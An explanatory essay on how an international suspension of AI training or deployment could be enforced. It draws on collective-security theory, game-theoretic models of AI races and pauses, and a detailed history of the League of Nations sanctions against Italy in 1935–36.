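# Enforcing an International Suspension of AI Systems

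## What an international suspension of AI systems involves

An international suspension of AI is an order, in force in many countries at once, to temporarily stop a named AI system or a class of AI work. It might cover a single model that has shown a dangerous ability, or all training above a certain size. Unlike a ban, a suspension has an end date, or at least conditions for ending, and developers must comply with it, unlike a voluntary pause. No treaty in force in December 2026 obliges states to suspend AI systems together, so any analysis of how such an order would work has to rely on proposals and on older fields, mainly economic sanctions, arms control and the law of war and peace.

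One of the more detailed proposals is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building smarter-than-human AI. It distinguishes a "Halt" from an "Off Switch". A Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, until the field has good reason to think that progress can resume without catastrophe. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose a Halt on demand. Barnett and Scher conceded that the political will for a Halt did not exist, and asked governments to build the switch first. The distinction is useful even to people who think the danger is much smaller, because suspending one faulty model for six weeks would require much of the same machinery.

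### Training, operation and supply

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers train the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips, adjusting the weights a little at a time. The processing power this takes is called compute. The chips sit in data centres, buildings full of computers with a large supply of electricity and cooling. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Many companies own no data centre and rent machines over the internet from a firm that owns one. This is called cloud hosting.

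A suspension can target a training run, a model in operation, or the supply of chips and services, and each stops in a different way.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which makes it fairly hard to hide and technically easy to interrupt. But developers regularly save the partly trained weights in case of breakdowns, so a run stopped in one place can resume elsewhere from the last saved copy. Training also continues after a model first works. Barnett and Scher's Halt would potentially cover both "pre-training", in which a model learns from a mass of general data, and "post-training", which later shapes its skills and behaviour.

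Stopping a model means stopping every running copy. The developer can do this alone if all the copies run in its own data centres. If the developer has published the weights or a thief has taken them, nobody has a full list of the copies. The weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and transfers over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A model stopped in one country can therefore still run on a server in another, where the first country's regulator has no authority.

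Cloud hosting can help or hinder enforcement. A customer in one country may rent machines in a second country from a company headquartered in a third. Each country is a jurisdiction, a territory whose authorities can make and enforce law. The government where the machines are located or the one where the company is headquartered may be able to cut the customer off, but each may also wait for the other to act.

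Supply is the least direct target, because stopping chip sales limits what buyers can do next but doesn't affect models already running on installed chips. Barnett and Scher still regard chips as a key means of control because large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many, officials can count them easily, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. They add that these conditions may not last. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that dangerous work requires, developers may spread work over scattered machines, and more countries may learn to make their own chips.

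### Five steps of enforcement

A suspension requires five steps, whatever its target. Someone detects the dangerous system or forbidden work, a designated body determines that the event justifying a suspension has happened, and an authority orders the stop. Companies and governments then carry out the order and maintain the suspension until it ends. A state that dislikes the suspension can stop cooperating at any step, often without openly refusing.

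Detection depends on access. A state can keep inspectors out of a data centre, withhold a company's test results, or put AI chips inside a military site, which Barnett and Scher identify as a problem for monitors. It can also choose not to look for violations itself.

Determination is the formal finding that the triggering event has happened. A state can dispute the facts or whether they meet the definition of the trigger. Governments might all agree that a "loss of control" over an AI system calls for suspension but disagree about whether a particular incident qualifies. If each state makes the finding for itself, a reluctant state can avoid the obligation entirely by finding that no triggering event has happened.

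At the ordering step, a state can vote no, use a veto if it has one, or ask for more time. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, the finding and the order are separate steps. The Council must first determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and only then may it decide on measures such as sanctions or force (de Wet and Wood, 2013, *Collective Security*). In principle the Council could declare an AI system a threat to the peace, because it has wide discretion over what counts as one. But *Revitalising UN Collective Security* (Johnstone, 2024) points out that the veto rules out Council-authorised action against any of the five permanent members. These include the United States and China, where most developers of frontier models are based.

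Governments then have to apply the order to the people who run the machines. A government can fail to pass the domestic law that would make the order binding on its companies. It can also exempt its armed forces, or set fines so low that offenders pay them and carry on.

Sustaining a suspension may be harder than ordering one. After some months, its drawbacks are obvious and the danger can look remote. A state can let inspections lapse, grant exceptions, or tolerate leakage, in which trade or activity moves to places that do not apply the measure. Barnett and Scher propose a short-term pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that might last decades, so almost all of the enforcement in their scheme would occur while the suspension is being sustained.

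Enforcement is discretionary when each member decides for itself whether, when and how far to carry out a collective measure. This is worrying even if most members mean well. For example, if each of the five steps independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 59 per cent of the time.

### Sanctions and direct shutdown

Most of the historical evidence on joint enforcement concerns sanctions, which act on the violator. Other governments stop trading with it, freeze its assets or refuse it chips until defiance becomes too damaging or the violator runs short of something it needs. The violator still decides whether to stop, unless the shortage itself ends the work. A direct shutdown acts on the system itself, as when an operator cuts the power, a cloud company closes an account or officials seal a machine room. The same measure can work either way. Closing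 a cloud account shuts down a model that runs on the rented machines, but it works as a sanction on a customer who only planned to rent more of them next year.

A suspension depends more on full participation than sanctions do. A violator sanctioned by the countries that account for 80 per cent of its trade loses roughly that share, at least until it finds new partners, whereas a model is still running after the countries that host 80 per cent of its copies shut them down. If ten jurisdictions host copies and each is 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent, again assuming that they decide independently.

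A shutdown can also require far fewer participants than cutting off the supply of chips. One government can stop a training run in a single data centre on its territory without anyone else acting. Denying chips to the same run from outside would require every country that could sell or re-export them to refuse to do so.

The timing of an AI suspension also differs from that of sanctions. A sanction can be legally in force on the first day and take months to hurt its target. A week's delay in a trade embargo is a setback, but usually one that the states imposing it can tolerate. Someone with control of the machines can shut down an AI model in minutes, but a delay of a few hours may be enough for a copy to be moved off-site, after which shutting down the original site achieves much less.

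Direct shutdown requires the consent of whoever controls the site, or a way to get past them. If the host government refuses, other states have to fall back on sanctions, sabotage or force.

### The four conditions

Four conditions, if they held, would close off most of a reluctant state's ways out.

An automatic trigger is a rule under which a defined event brings the suspension into force without a new vote to impose it. It addresses the step of ordering the suspension, which vetoes and requests for more time can block or delay. It does not by itself settle who decides whether the event has happened.

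A suspension has immediate effect if it binds from the moment of the trigger or order, with no waiting period or need for new national legislation, and if the people who control the systems can act on it at once. Immediate effect is different from automaticity, and a suspension can have one without the other. For example, a rule that imposes a suspension thirty days after a model fails a certain test is automatic but not immediate. If a council debates for a week and then issues a decision that binds the same night, the suspension has immediate effect but is not automatic.

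Strictly, universal membership means that every state is a party to the agreement. A weaker version covers every state that hosts, or could soon host, the relevant chips, models or services. A non-party has not joined the agreement and is not bound by it. Membership affects detection because inspectors generally need a legal right of entry. It also affects carrying out and sustaining the suspension, because suspended activity can leak to non-parties.

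A shared enforcement force is a group of people and equipment that a common body can send without asking each contributing government again. Soldiers are the traditional example, and Article 43 of the UN Charter provided for them. For AI, the force might consist mostly of inspectors and engineers. It would help carry out and sustain a suspension, and the inspectors would also help with detection.

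Under these conditions, the most vulnerable step is determining that a triggering event has occurred. Kolb (2007), in *The Eternal Problem of Collective Security*, argues that the event must be defined and that a single collective body must decide whether it has occurred, with its decision binding every member. Kolb cites Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations as a warning. Its non-military sanctions were automatic on paper until the members resolved that each would judge for itself whether a breach had taken place. An automatic trigger is therefore of little use without a common determination, and it makes sense to treat the two as a single requirement.

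### Where the conditions come from

The conditions come from the theory of collective security, a system in which members promise to act together against any member that breaks the peace. Unlike an alliance, which is directed against an outside enemy, a collective security system deals with a potential aggressor that comes, as Kolb puts it, from the "inside". This is why membership was originally meant to be universal, since a state that never joined has made none of the promises.

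Collective enforcement among states is an old idea. Tsagourias and White's *Collective Security* describes a 1713 plan by the French writer Abbé de Saint-Pierre for a union of European states with a senate. If a member started a war without authority or ignored a decision of the union, all the others would make war on it under a jointly appointed commander. Frederick the Great mocked the plan for lacking the consent of Europe.

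Andreatta (1996), in *Collective Security*, gives the fullest account of the strict version, including all four conditions. In this "maximalist" model, membership is universal, and any violation requires an immediate response from every member, with no discretion. Members place forces under multilateral command or at least earmark them for common use. Andreatta summarizes the model with the political scientist Inis Claude's formula, "security for all states, by the action of all states, against any state". The "minimalist" alternative keeps the common purpose but lets states opt out. In Andreatta's illustration, which imagines ten aggressions, ordinary self-interested balancing might produce a response to five and minimalist collective security to seven or eight, while maximalist collective security must respond to all ten. Andreatta prefers the minimalist version, arguing that states without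 a world government above them will not reliably give up their discretion, and that a rigid system can do harm when it works at the wrong moment. The UN is some way from the maximalist model, since Johnstone notes that a collective response is not obligatory and that every military operation depends on volunteers.

Claude's chapter "Collective Security as an Approach to Peace", in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), divides the preconditions for collective security into subjective and objective ones. The subjective ones concern what governments and peoples believe. They must accept that aggression anywhere can spread and that their own interests lie with the international order. They must be willing to give up some control over their armed forces and to act against any aggressor, even a friendly state, and they must have confidence that the system will work. The objective ones concern the distribution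 of power. There should be several great powers of roughly equal strength, universal membership, substantial disarmament, and enough economic interdependence that no state can ignore an embargo.

Parts of this list are discouraging when applied to AI. Frontier development is concentrated in two countries, and Andreatta considers a world of two dominant powers the worst case for collective security, since neither has much to fear from all the others combined. Interdependence looks better for now because few firms can make advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher expect that this advantage might erode. They also observe that most technologies the world has restricted offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be very useful, economically and militarily, before its development has to stop.

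Andreatta adds another precondition, a clear and agreed definition of the offence, which states need in order to determine whether one has occurred. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after blaming it for a series of terrorist attacks. If terrorism counted as aggression, every state should have opposed Libya, and if it did not, every state should have opposed the United States. This problem would be harder for an AI suspension, because an invasion is at least visible, while the evidence against a dangerous model that has not yet caused harm may consist of test results that only its developer holds.

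Timing is also a problem, and better treaty drafting cannot solve it. Andreatta argues that states tend to be least willing to enforce collective security when they are most able to. In calm periods they have resources to spare but see little reason to use them, and in tense periods they see the reason but keep their resources for their own defence. Collective security has a chance only between these extremes. For AI, this would mean that governments find it easiest to agree on a suspension while the danger still seems hypothetical, which is also when they feel the least need for one.

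## Why states that may choose whether to enforce often do not

A state that wants to break a suspension, for example by secretly resuming a training run, has to guess what the others will do about it. They can punish it only if they notice, and even then they may decide not to. If the state simply compares expected gains and losses, it will hold back only when

probability of detection × probability of enforcement × penalty > gain from the violation

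where the probability of enforcement is the chance that others act once they know.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a violation and lose 40 if punished. If others would detect the violation 80 per cent of the time and act on 90 per cent of detections, the expected penalty is 28.8 and the state complies. If they would act on only 20 per cent of detections, the expected penalty drops to 6.4 and the state gains by violating. Even perfect inspection would raise the expected penalty only to 8. A harsher penalty would deter more if enforcement stayed as likely, but harsher penalties tend to place a heavier burden on the states that impose them, which makes those states less likely to act.

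Detection and enforcement both failed under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships in the 1920s. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics hindered a response to those that American officials knew about or suspected.

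The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how likely detection must be to make cheating unattractive when two rival countries have both paused frontier AI. In an illustrative example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater ends up in an open race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make it unattractive. That threshold is fairly low, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

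Gan's figure depends on the rival always responding when it detects cheating. If it responded only half the time, the chance of detection would have to be about 64 per cent, and if it responded less than 32 per cent of the time, no amount of monitoring would be enough. Gan expects a response because the cheated country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. But restarting ends the suspension. Sanctions or a chip embargo might preserve it, at a cost to the states that impose them.

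Deterring cheating also becomes more expensive the longer a pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later catches up sooner. In Gan's example, the time available to detect cheating falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years, and monitoring has to become about twice as intensive to keep the same odds of detection. After nearly 19 months, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

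### The cost of enforcing for everyone else

In a hypothetical group of ten states, each can impose a sanction on a violator. Imposing it costs a state 3, in lost trade for example, and makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states. The group gains 10 for a cost of 3, so every state would like all ten to enforce. But each state loses 2 by enforcing. If all ten enforce, each ends up with 7, while a state that abstains when the other nine enforce gets 9.

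A self-interested state therefore abstains unless it would lose at least 2 by abstaining. The others could threaten it with a fine or with exclusion from some benefit, but whoever carries out the threat also loses by doing so. Each state would like to be exempt from the suspension while others observe it, and punishment is supposed to solve this first-order free-rider problem. But each state would also like others to do the punishing, which is the second-order free-rider problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which reports experiments with language models in a cooperation game, describes the same dilemma, in which sanctions can raise cooperation but leave whoever imposes them worse off.

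If one large power had much more at stake, so that enforcement was worth 4 to it rather than 1, it would enforce alone and the others could free-ride. That may be enough while the large power wants the rule enforced, but it doesn't help when the large power is the violator. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) examines such a case, in which NATO members must decide whether to resist coercion by the alliance's strongest member. A member that stays quiet while others act is free-riding, and each member most wants to avoid acting alone. Members enforce if they value the norm and each other's future support more than what they would save by staying out, and if they believe that enough others will act.

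### When one open state is enough

The effect of a few abstentions depends on whether enforcement needs every state to take part. Suppose each of the ten states enforces independently with a probability of 0.8. If their penalties add up, as trade sanctions roughly do, the violator faces 80 per cent of the full pressure on average, and there is an 88 per cent chance that at least seven states take part. But if the banned activity can move to any state that does not enforce, all ten must enforce, and the chance of that is about 11 per cent. If each state's probability is 0.95, the chance rises to about 60 per cent, as in the earlier example of ten host jurisdictions. To reach 90 per cent, each state would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

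These figures assume that the states decide independently, which is unlikely. If all ten follow the same ally's lead or rely on the same factual finding, they will tend to act together. If they always did, the chance of full closure would rise from 11 to 80 per cent, but there would also be a 20 per cent chance that no state enforces. One state's enforcement could also make the others less likely to enforce, because hosting the displaced work becomes more profitable for the states that remain open. If the states took turns so that two of the ten were always open, each would still enforce 80 per cent of the time, but full closure would never happen.

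Whether a state enforces also depends on what it expects other states to do. Suppose full closure is worth 10 to each state, anything less is worth nothing, and the cost of enforcing is still 3. No state can free-ride in this case, because if one stays out, every state gets nothing. But a state that expects each of the nine others to enforce with a probability of 0.8 sees only a 13 per cent chance that all of them will. Its expected return is 1.3, which is less than the cost of 3, so it stays out. If the others reason the same way, they stay out too, and the estimate of 0.8 was too high. At a probability of 0.95, the expected return is 6.3 and the state joins. The threshold for joining is about 0.87. Full closure can therefore be stable once states trust each other to enforce, but a modest loss of confidence can end it.

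An AI suspension could resemble either kind of case. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A ban on large training runs can still work when some states abstain, if those states have few chips and cannot get many more. A ban on running a model whose weights have already spread is much closer to the case in which one open state is enough to defeat it.

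### Is punishment what keeps states in line?

Many international lawyers think it is wrong to start by treating states as calculating violators, as the reasoning so far has done. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and that most breaches are not deliberate. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Their bureaucracies then follow the rules by routine, because reconsidering every obligation would take time and staff they don't have. States also feel bound by their treaties. Chayes and Chayes point out that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have made a limited response, but building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas.

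What Downs and colleagues call the managerial school holds that states break treaties mostly because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions have changed in ways they cannot control. Its remedies are clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. It gives sanctions little part because it considers them costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

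Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement is rare, but they reject the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school official who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little of them. A proper comparison of compliance must therefore account for a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

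A model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper commitments are harder to enforce. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them, but each can cheat until the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The punishment doesn't have to be proportionate to the harm, but the cheater must lose at least as much as it gained.

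Downs and colleagues found that many well-observed treaties were shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention a whaling convention whose members kept fully to their quotas, which were so high that the whale population collapsed. But when trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also strengthened the procedures for punishing violations.

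This argument also has awkward cases, such as the START agreement, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 per cent and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may not have differed much from what would have happened anyway. That may be right, but the same reply could explain away almost any deep treaty that worked without punishment, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

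The enforcement school has the better case where an AI suspension would require the most change. A government that has to stop its leading companies from training frontier models is giving up something it was about to do, and may think that a rival will gain from its restraint. For a country with no frontier developers, the same agreement may require little change, and its problems may be those that Chayes and Chayes describe, such as an unclear definition of the forbidden work or a shortage of people who can inspect a data centre. The managerial remedies would help there, and also where the agreement requires more, since a vague rule gives a deliberate violator an excuse.

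Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, not perfect observance. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective punishments do not require perfect coordination among all signatories. Both positions are reasonable if each state's compliance adds to the treaty's effect, but they offer little reassurance if a single state that allows AI development is enough to defeat the suspension.

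### The "Manhattan Trap"

The depth of a suspension depends on what a state would have done without it, and fear could change that. A government that expects a dangerous AI system to destroy its builder along with everyone else gives up very little by stopping. If all the important governments believed this, a suspension might need hardly any enforcement.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most developed argument of this kind in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in a programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. They accept the proposal's premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that rivals would therefore have reason to attack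 the project before it was finished. They also argue that losing control of a system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it, and that even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

The argument depends on whether the race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, two situations from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

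With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other state will also hold back. Verification would therefore not need to be close to perfect. As for punishment, Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understood the danger, fear of the conflict that a race would cause "may be enforcement enough".

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other, and if it were worth 11, no amount of confidence would be enough. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a successful secret advance is worth more than mutual restraint. But this depends on the assumption that one country advancing alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If that chance were above 34 per cent and everything else in Gan's formula stayed the same,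 a secret advance would no longer be worth more than mutual restraint. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that racing is the dominant choice in AI even when everyone understands the collective harm. That holds only if the harm to the racing state itself is small enough, and whether it is remains in dispute.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the dependence explicit. In their model, racing adds a 15 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligent system, and the question is how bad each state thinks that would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. For two equally advanced rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give roughly these results:

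| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | What self-interested states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Either both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

The trust dilemma is the middle row. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 on their scale instead of 1, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model of two competing firms. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, restraint can last but unrestrained racing cannot. At risks in between, either is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

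Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would be equally bad for both states and leave differing beliefs to later work, yet differing beliefs are the main problem for the "Manhattan Trap" argument. Suppose one government thinks losing control would be 5 times as bad as winning would be good, and the other thinks it would be only as bad as winning would be good. The less worried government races regardless, so the more worried one races too, though it would have paused with a willing partner. This can happen even if both governments are rational and one of them is right about the danger.

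Taking the danger seriously does not guarantee restraint either. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds the system. They say a state would make this choice without cooperation, and believe that an agreement would remove the reason for it. But the agreement would have to be credible, and deterrence may still help make it so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also find a trust dilemma, but only after counting the effects of deterrence as well as cooperation, and only if the leading nations come to understand the risks.

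Barnett offers a more modest version of the argument. Leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force against a violator, but those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others. This is plausible for the United States and China, which each have a great deal to lose and could each expect their own response to make a difference. It is less convincing for a smaller state that joined under pressure or in exchange for access to chips. Such a state might observe the suspension but leave the punishing to others because, like the states that would give up 3 to get 1 back, it would lose more than it gained by punishing a violator.

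Katzke and Futerman also limit their argument to superintelligence, so it does not support a general power to suspend AI. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. A suspension might instead concern a model that criminals use to attack hospitals. Such a model is dangerous but unlikely to destroy the state that hosts it, and that state could easily earn more from keeping the model running than it would lose from its share of the harm.

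## The League of Nations sanctions against Italy

In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had founded to keep the peace, and 52 governments joined in sanctions against Italy. Seven months later Italy had conquered Ethiopia. This is the usual evidence that states will not enforce a rule well enough if each decides for itself how to do it. Each of the four conditions seems to address something that went wrong. Members judged the breach for themselves and took weeks to act, the United States had never joined, and the League had no forces of its own. But Britain and France may not have wanted to stop Italy badly enough to risk a war with it, in which case better rules might have changed very little.

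### What the members had promised

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council before going to war. Under Article 16, a member that broke this rule automatically committed an act of war against all the others, which undertook "immediately to subject it to the severance of all trade or financial relations". The military commitment was weaker. The Council, a small body on which the great powers had permanent seats, was required only to "recommend" what forces each government should contribute.

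On paper, trade sanctions under Article 16 were automatic and immediate. But in October 1921, before anyone had used the article, the Assembly of all the members loosened it with a set of resolutions, which the *Evening Post*'s *Economic Sanctions* (1935) reprinted during the Ethiopian crisis. Each member was to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give an opinion and recommend a date for sanctions to start, but it could let some states delay. Members could begin with mild measures and tighten them later. The Assembly also warned in the resolutions that neglecting Article 16 would break the treaty.

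The Geneva Protocol of 1924 would have tightened the rules again. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, refusing arbitration would have counted as aggression, and military help would have become obligatory once two thirds of the Council had voted for it, though each state's contribution would still have depended on its location and armaments. The Assembly recommended the Protocol by 48 votes to none. But according to *The Geneva Protocol* (Miller, 1925), it could take effect only after 13 members had ratified it, including three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and after a disarmament conference had adopted a plan. A new Conservative government in Britain refused to ratify it, and it never came into force.

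### From invasion to sanctions

Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, a group of wells near Italian Somaliland, in December 1934, and the League Council first discussed the dispute the next month. Italy spent much of 1935 sending an army to its East African colonies. *The economic weapon* (Mulder, 2022) puts its size at nearly 390,000 troops. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October.

The League reached its verdict quickly. The minutes, reproduced in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936) from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, show that the Council appointed a committee of six on 5 October. On 7 October the committee reported that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant. Italy's delegate asked for one more day to consult Rome, but the Council refused, and all fourteen other governments at the table accepted the report that day. Italy was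 a permanent member of the Council but could not block the finding. White notes in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* that the Covenant discounted the votes of the parties to a dispute, which made it potentially stronger in this respect than the UN Charter with its veto.

The finding did not bind the rest of the League. The Assembly's president explained that each government had to give its own assent, held no vote, and took silence as agreement. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* counts 50 of the 54 members present in favour. Austria, Hungary and Albania dissented along with Italy. Austria was grateful to Italy for defending its independence, Hungary relied on exports to Italy, and Albania was Italy's ally. This step took eight days and produced near unanimity, even though letting each state judge for itself looks like the weakest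 part of the process on paper.

Choosing the sanctions and applying them took longer. The participating governments agreed on an arms embargo on 11 October, a ban on loans on 14 October, and two trade measures on 19 October. The trade measures took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion. By the end of January 1936, the Canadian collection shows, participation stood as follows:

| Measure | Governments accepting it | Governments reporting it in force |
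|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | 52 | 50 |
| Ban on loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| Ban on imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| Ban on certain exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |

Some of the delay came from the ordinary process of passing laws. The 1921 resolutions had urged governments to prepare the necessary laws in advance, but in January the parliaments of Argentina, Nicaragua and Uruguay were still considering some of the measures.

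Britain, France and the Soviet Union took part in the sanctions. Austria, Hungary, Albania and Paraguay applied none of them. Switzerland said it would judge for itself which sanctions put its neutrality at risk, and did not adopt the import ban. The United States, Germany and Japan were outside the League.

The participants also tried to share the cost of enforcement. 46 governments accepted a fifth measure, under which they were to support one another commercially against losses from the sanctions. As part of this, South Africa offered not to sign trade agreements giving tariff concessions to League members that stayed out of the sanctions. This was a fairly cheap way to punish free-riding, since withholding a future concession costs less than cutting off existing trade.

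### Oil and the Suez Canal

The export ban covered rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, several metals used in steel alloys, and pack animals. It left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel, because the committee had limited the list to goods whose supply its members controlled. A Spanish delegate complained that banning iron ore was useless while Italy could buy all the iron and steel it needed. Winston Churchill later dismissed the whole programme as "half-hearted sanctions" (quoted in TWL Ethiopia, *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*).

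On 6 November, on a proposal from Canada's delegate, the committee agreed in principle to extend the embargo to oil, coal, iron and steel once conditions would make the extension effective. France took this to mean that the main producers outside the League had to join first. Canada's government then announced that its delegate had given a personal opinion. In January the committee asked experts to study an oil embargo, and they reported on 12 February 1936, fourteen weeks after the agreement in principle.

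The experts estimated that an oil embargo would become fully effective in three to three and a half months if every country took part. It would also work if League members imposed it and the United States limited its exports to their pre-1935 level, about 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil. If League members acted alone, the embargo would only make oil harder to get and more expensive for Italy. According to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*, American exports to Italy had already risen sharply, and the US Senate refused to give President Franklin Roosevelt the power to stop them.

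The committee therefore spent about as long considering an oil embargo as a universal embargo would have needed to take full effect. If the experts' estimate also held for November, a universal embargo that started with the other trade measures on 18 November would have taken full effect by about the beginning of March. One that started on 12 February would have taken full effect in the second half of May, after Italian troops had entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May.

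Even the earlier date might not have saved Ethiopia. The experts used "effective" to mean that Italy could no longer cover most of its total oil needs, about 3.5 million tons a year. They put consumption in the war zone at only 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, a tenth of the total at most, and thought Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935. A government willing to ration everyone else could probably have supplied the army for some time. However, not all of the stock was the right kind of fuel, and the ships and factories behind the army needed oil too. The CIA's review of Mulder's book, also called *The Economic Weapon*, mentions that the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini later expressed relief that oil sanctions never came. That suggests he feared them, but he may have been wrong about their likely effect.

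Closing the Suez Canal would have been closer to a direct shutdown than to a sanction. Italian troops and supplies reached East Africa through the canal, and would otherwise have had to sail around the whole continent. Britain had enough ships to close it without help from the United States or most of the League. An 1888 treaty kept the canal open to all ships, but according to White, lawyers at the time read the Covenant as overriding conflicting treaties between members.

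Britain and France left the Suez Canal open. Mulder writes that any serious threat would have included closing it, but the two governments feared provoking Mussolini into war against them and wanted to keep a settlement possible. In September, before the invasion, they had agreed on moderate sanctions aimed mainly at Italy's exports. According to EHNE, they were also counting on Italy to help contain Hitler's Germany.

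On 10 December 1935, three weeks after the trade sanctions began, Britain and France sent both sides a peace plan by the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval. Ethiopia would give up land in the north and the south-east and receive an outlet to the sea. Italy would get exclusive economic rights across a large zone of southern Ethiopia. Britain and France replied to critics that the League had encouraged them to look for a settlement. This was true, but the plan rewarded Italy for its invasion while the League was trying to punish it. An outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign, and the plan collapsed. The sanctions ended on 15 July 1936, ten weeks after the fall of Addis Ababa.

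### What the sanctions cost Italy

Britain and France intended the import ban to drain Italy of the gold and foreign currency it needed to pay for the war. Italy's gold reserves fell from about 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to about 3 billion a year later. But the trade sanctions were in force for only the last six weeks of that period, so preparations for the war probably caused most of the loss.

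The effect on trade is harder to measure because Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics, and the League's experts had to draw up a questionnaire asking other governments about their trade with Italy. The oil report suggests that Italy could still buy what it most needed. It imported nearly 3 million tons of oil in 1934 and about 3.8 million in 1935, and its stocks may have grown by another 50,000 tons in January 1936, when the sanctions were already in force.

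Mulder describes how Mussolini had also prepared by stockpiling raw materials, controlling currency and capital, and imposing harsh austerity at home. A month into the sanctions, the regime called on Italian women to donate their jewellery so that it could melt down the gold. According to the CIA's review, League governments had calculated that the sanctions would bite before the Italian army reached Addis Ababa, but the army got there first. Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023) also concludes that the war ended before the sanctions had their full effect. A chip embargo could likewise work too slowly to stop a state that had already begun a forbidden training run.

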